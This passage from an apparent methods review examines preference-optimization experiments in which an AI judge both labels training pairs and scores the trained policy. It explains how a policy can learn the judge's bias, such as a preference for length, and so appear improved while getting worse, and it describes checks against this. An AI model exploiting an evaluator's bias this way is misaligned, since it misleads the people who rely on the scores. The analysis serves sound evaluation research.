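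Larger experiments by Gao and colleagues show clearly that wrong labels on 40% of pairs do harm. A setup that can't detect that harm is unlikely to detect the effect of a change in calibration, which leaves the preferred response in each pair the same. Null results from small models and a few hundred pairs therefore don't show that calibration is unimportant. Lee and colleagues found a clear difference between policies trained with two labeling prompts, but they varied the judge's accuracy, not its calibration.

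### When the labeling judge also grades the policy

Many of these experiments used the same judge to label the training pairs and to evaluate the trained policy. The more closely a policy has learned the judge's bias, the higher it scores, so training that made its answers worse can appear to have improved them. Suppose training has made a policy's answers longer and slightly worse, so that readers would prefer them to the starting model's only 43% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.3. If the judge adds 0.8 to the log-odds of longer answers, the result is +0.5, and the judge reports a win rate of 62%.

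The UltraFeedback test of DPO-PRO illustrates the risk. With the narrowest range and no added noise, DPO-PRO beat DPO when evaluated with Eurus, which had supplied the labels, but not when evaluated with GPT-4o-mini. The difference could be due to chance, but if Eurus had been the only evaluator, DPO-PRO would have looked clearly better.

In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, PaLM 2-L labeled the pairs, scored the results, and wrote the reference answers used to select checkpoints. The results also depended on the opponent. With PaLM 2-L judging the everyday plans, conservative DPO's win rate was 7 points below ordinary DPO's against PaLM 2-L's plans and 31 points below it against GPT-4's. In the margin-matching experiments on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 both rated the training answers and scored MT-Bench.

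Two losses can still be compared when the same judge labels the training data and evaluates the policies, since both policies learned from the same labels. But the comparison favors whichever loss follows the judge more closely, and losses that use p differ from hard-label DPO in how closely they follow it. If the judge is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, a weighted loss will learn that mistake faster than the rest of the data, and the judge will then score the mistake as an improvement.

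Switching to a different judge helps only if the new judge doesn't share the bias. On problems with known answers, one can check the policy's answers directly instead. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this throughout training, recording whether each answer was correct without using that information in the reward. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the reward would have risen relative to the true accuracy, but the gap between them stayed roughly constant for all 100 steps.

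There is no good substitute for human evaluation of open-ended answers. Galatolo and Beloucif had four annotators compare 250 pairs of answers, and the annotators' preferences were in the same direction as those of the automated judge. This small check covered three combinations of model and training method but not the runs with label smoothing, so it's unclear whether people would have seen the same benefit from less confident labels.
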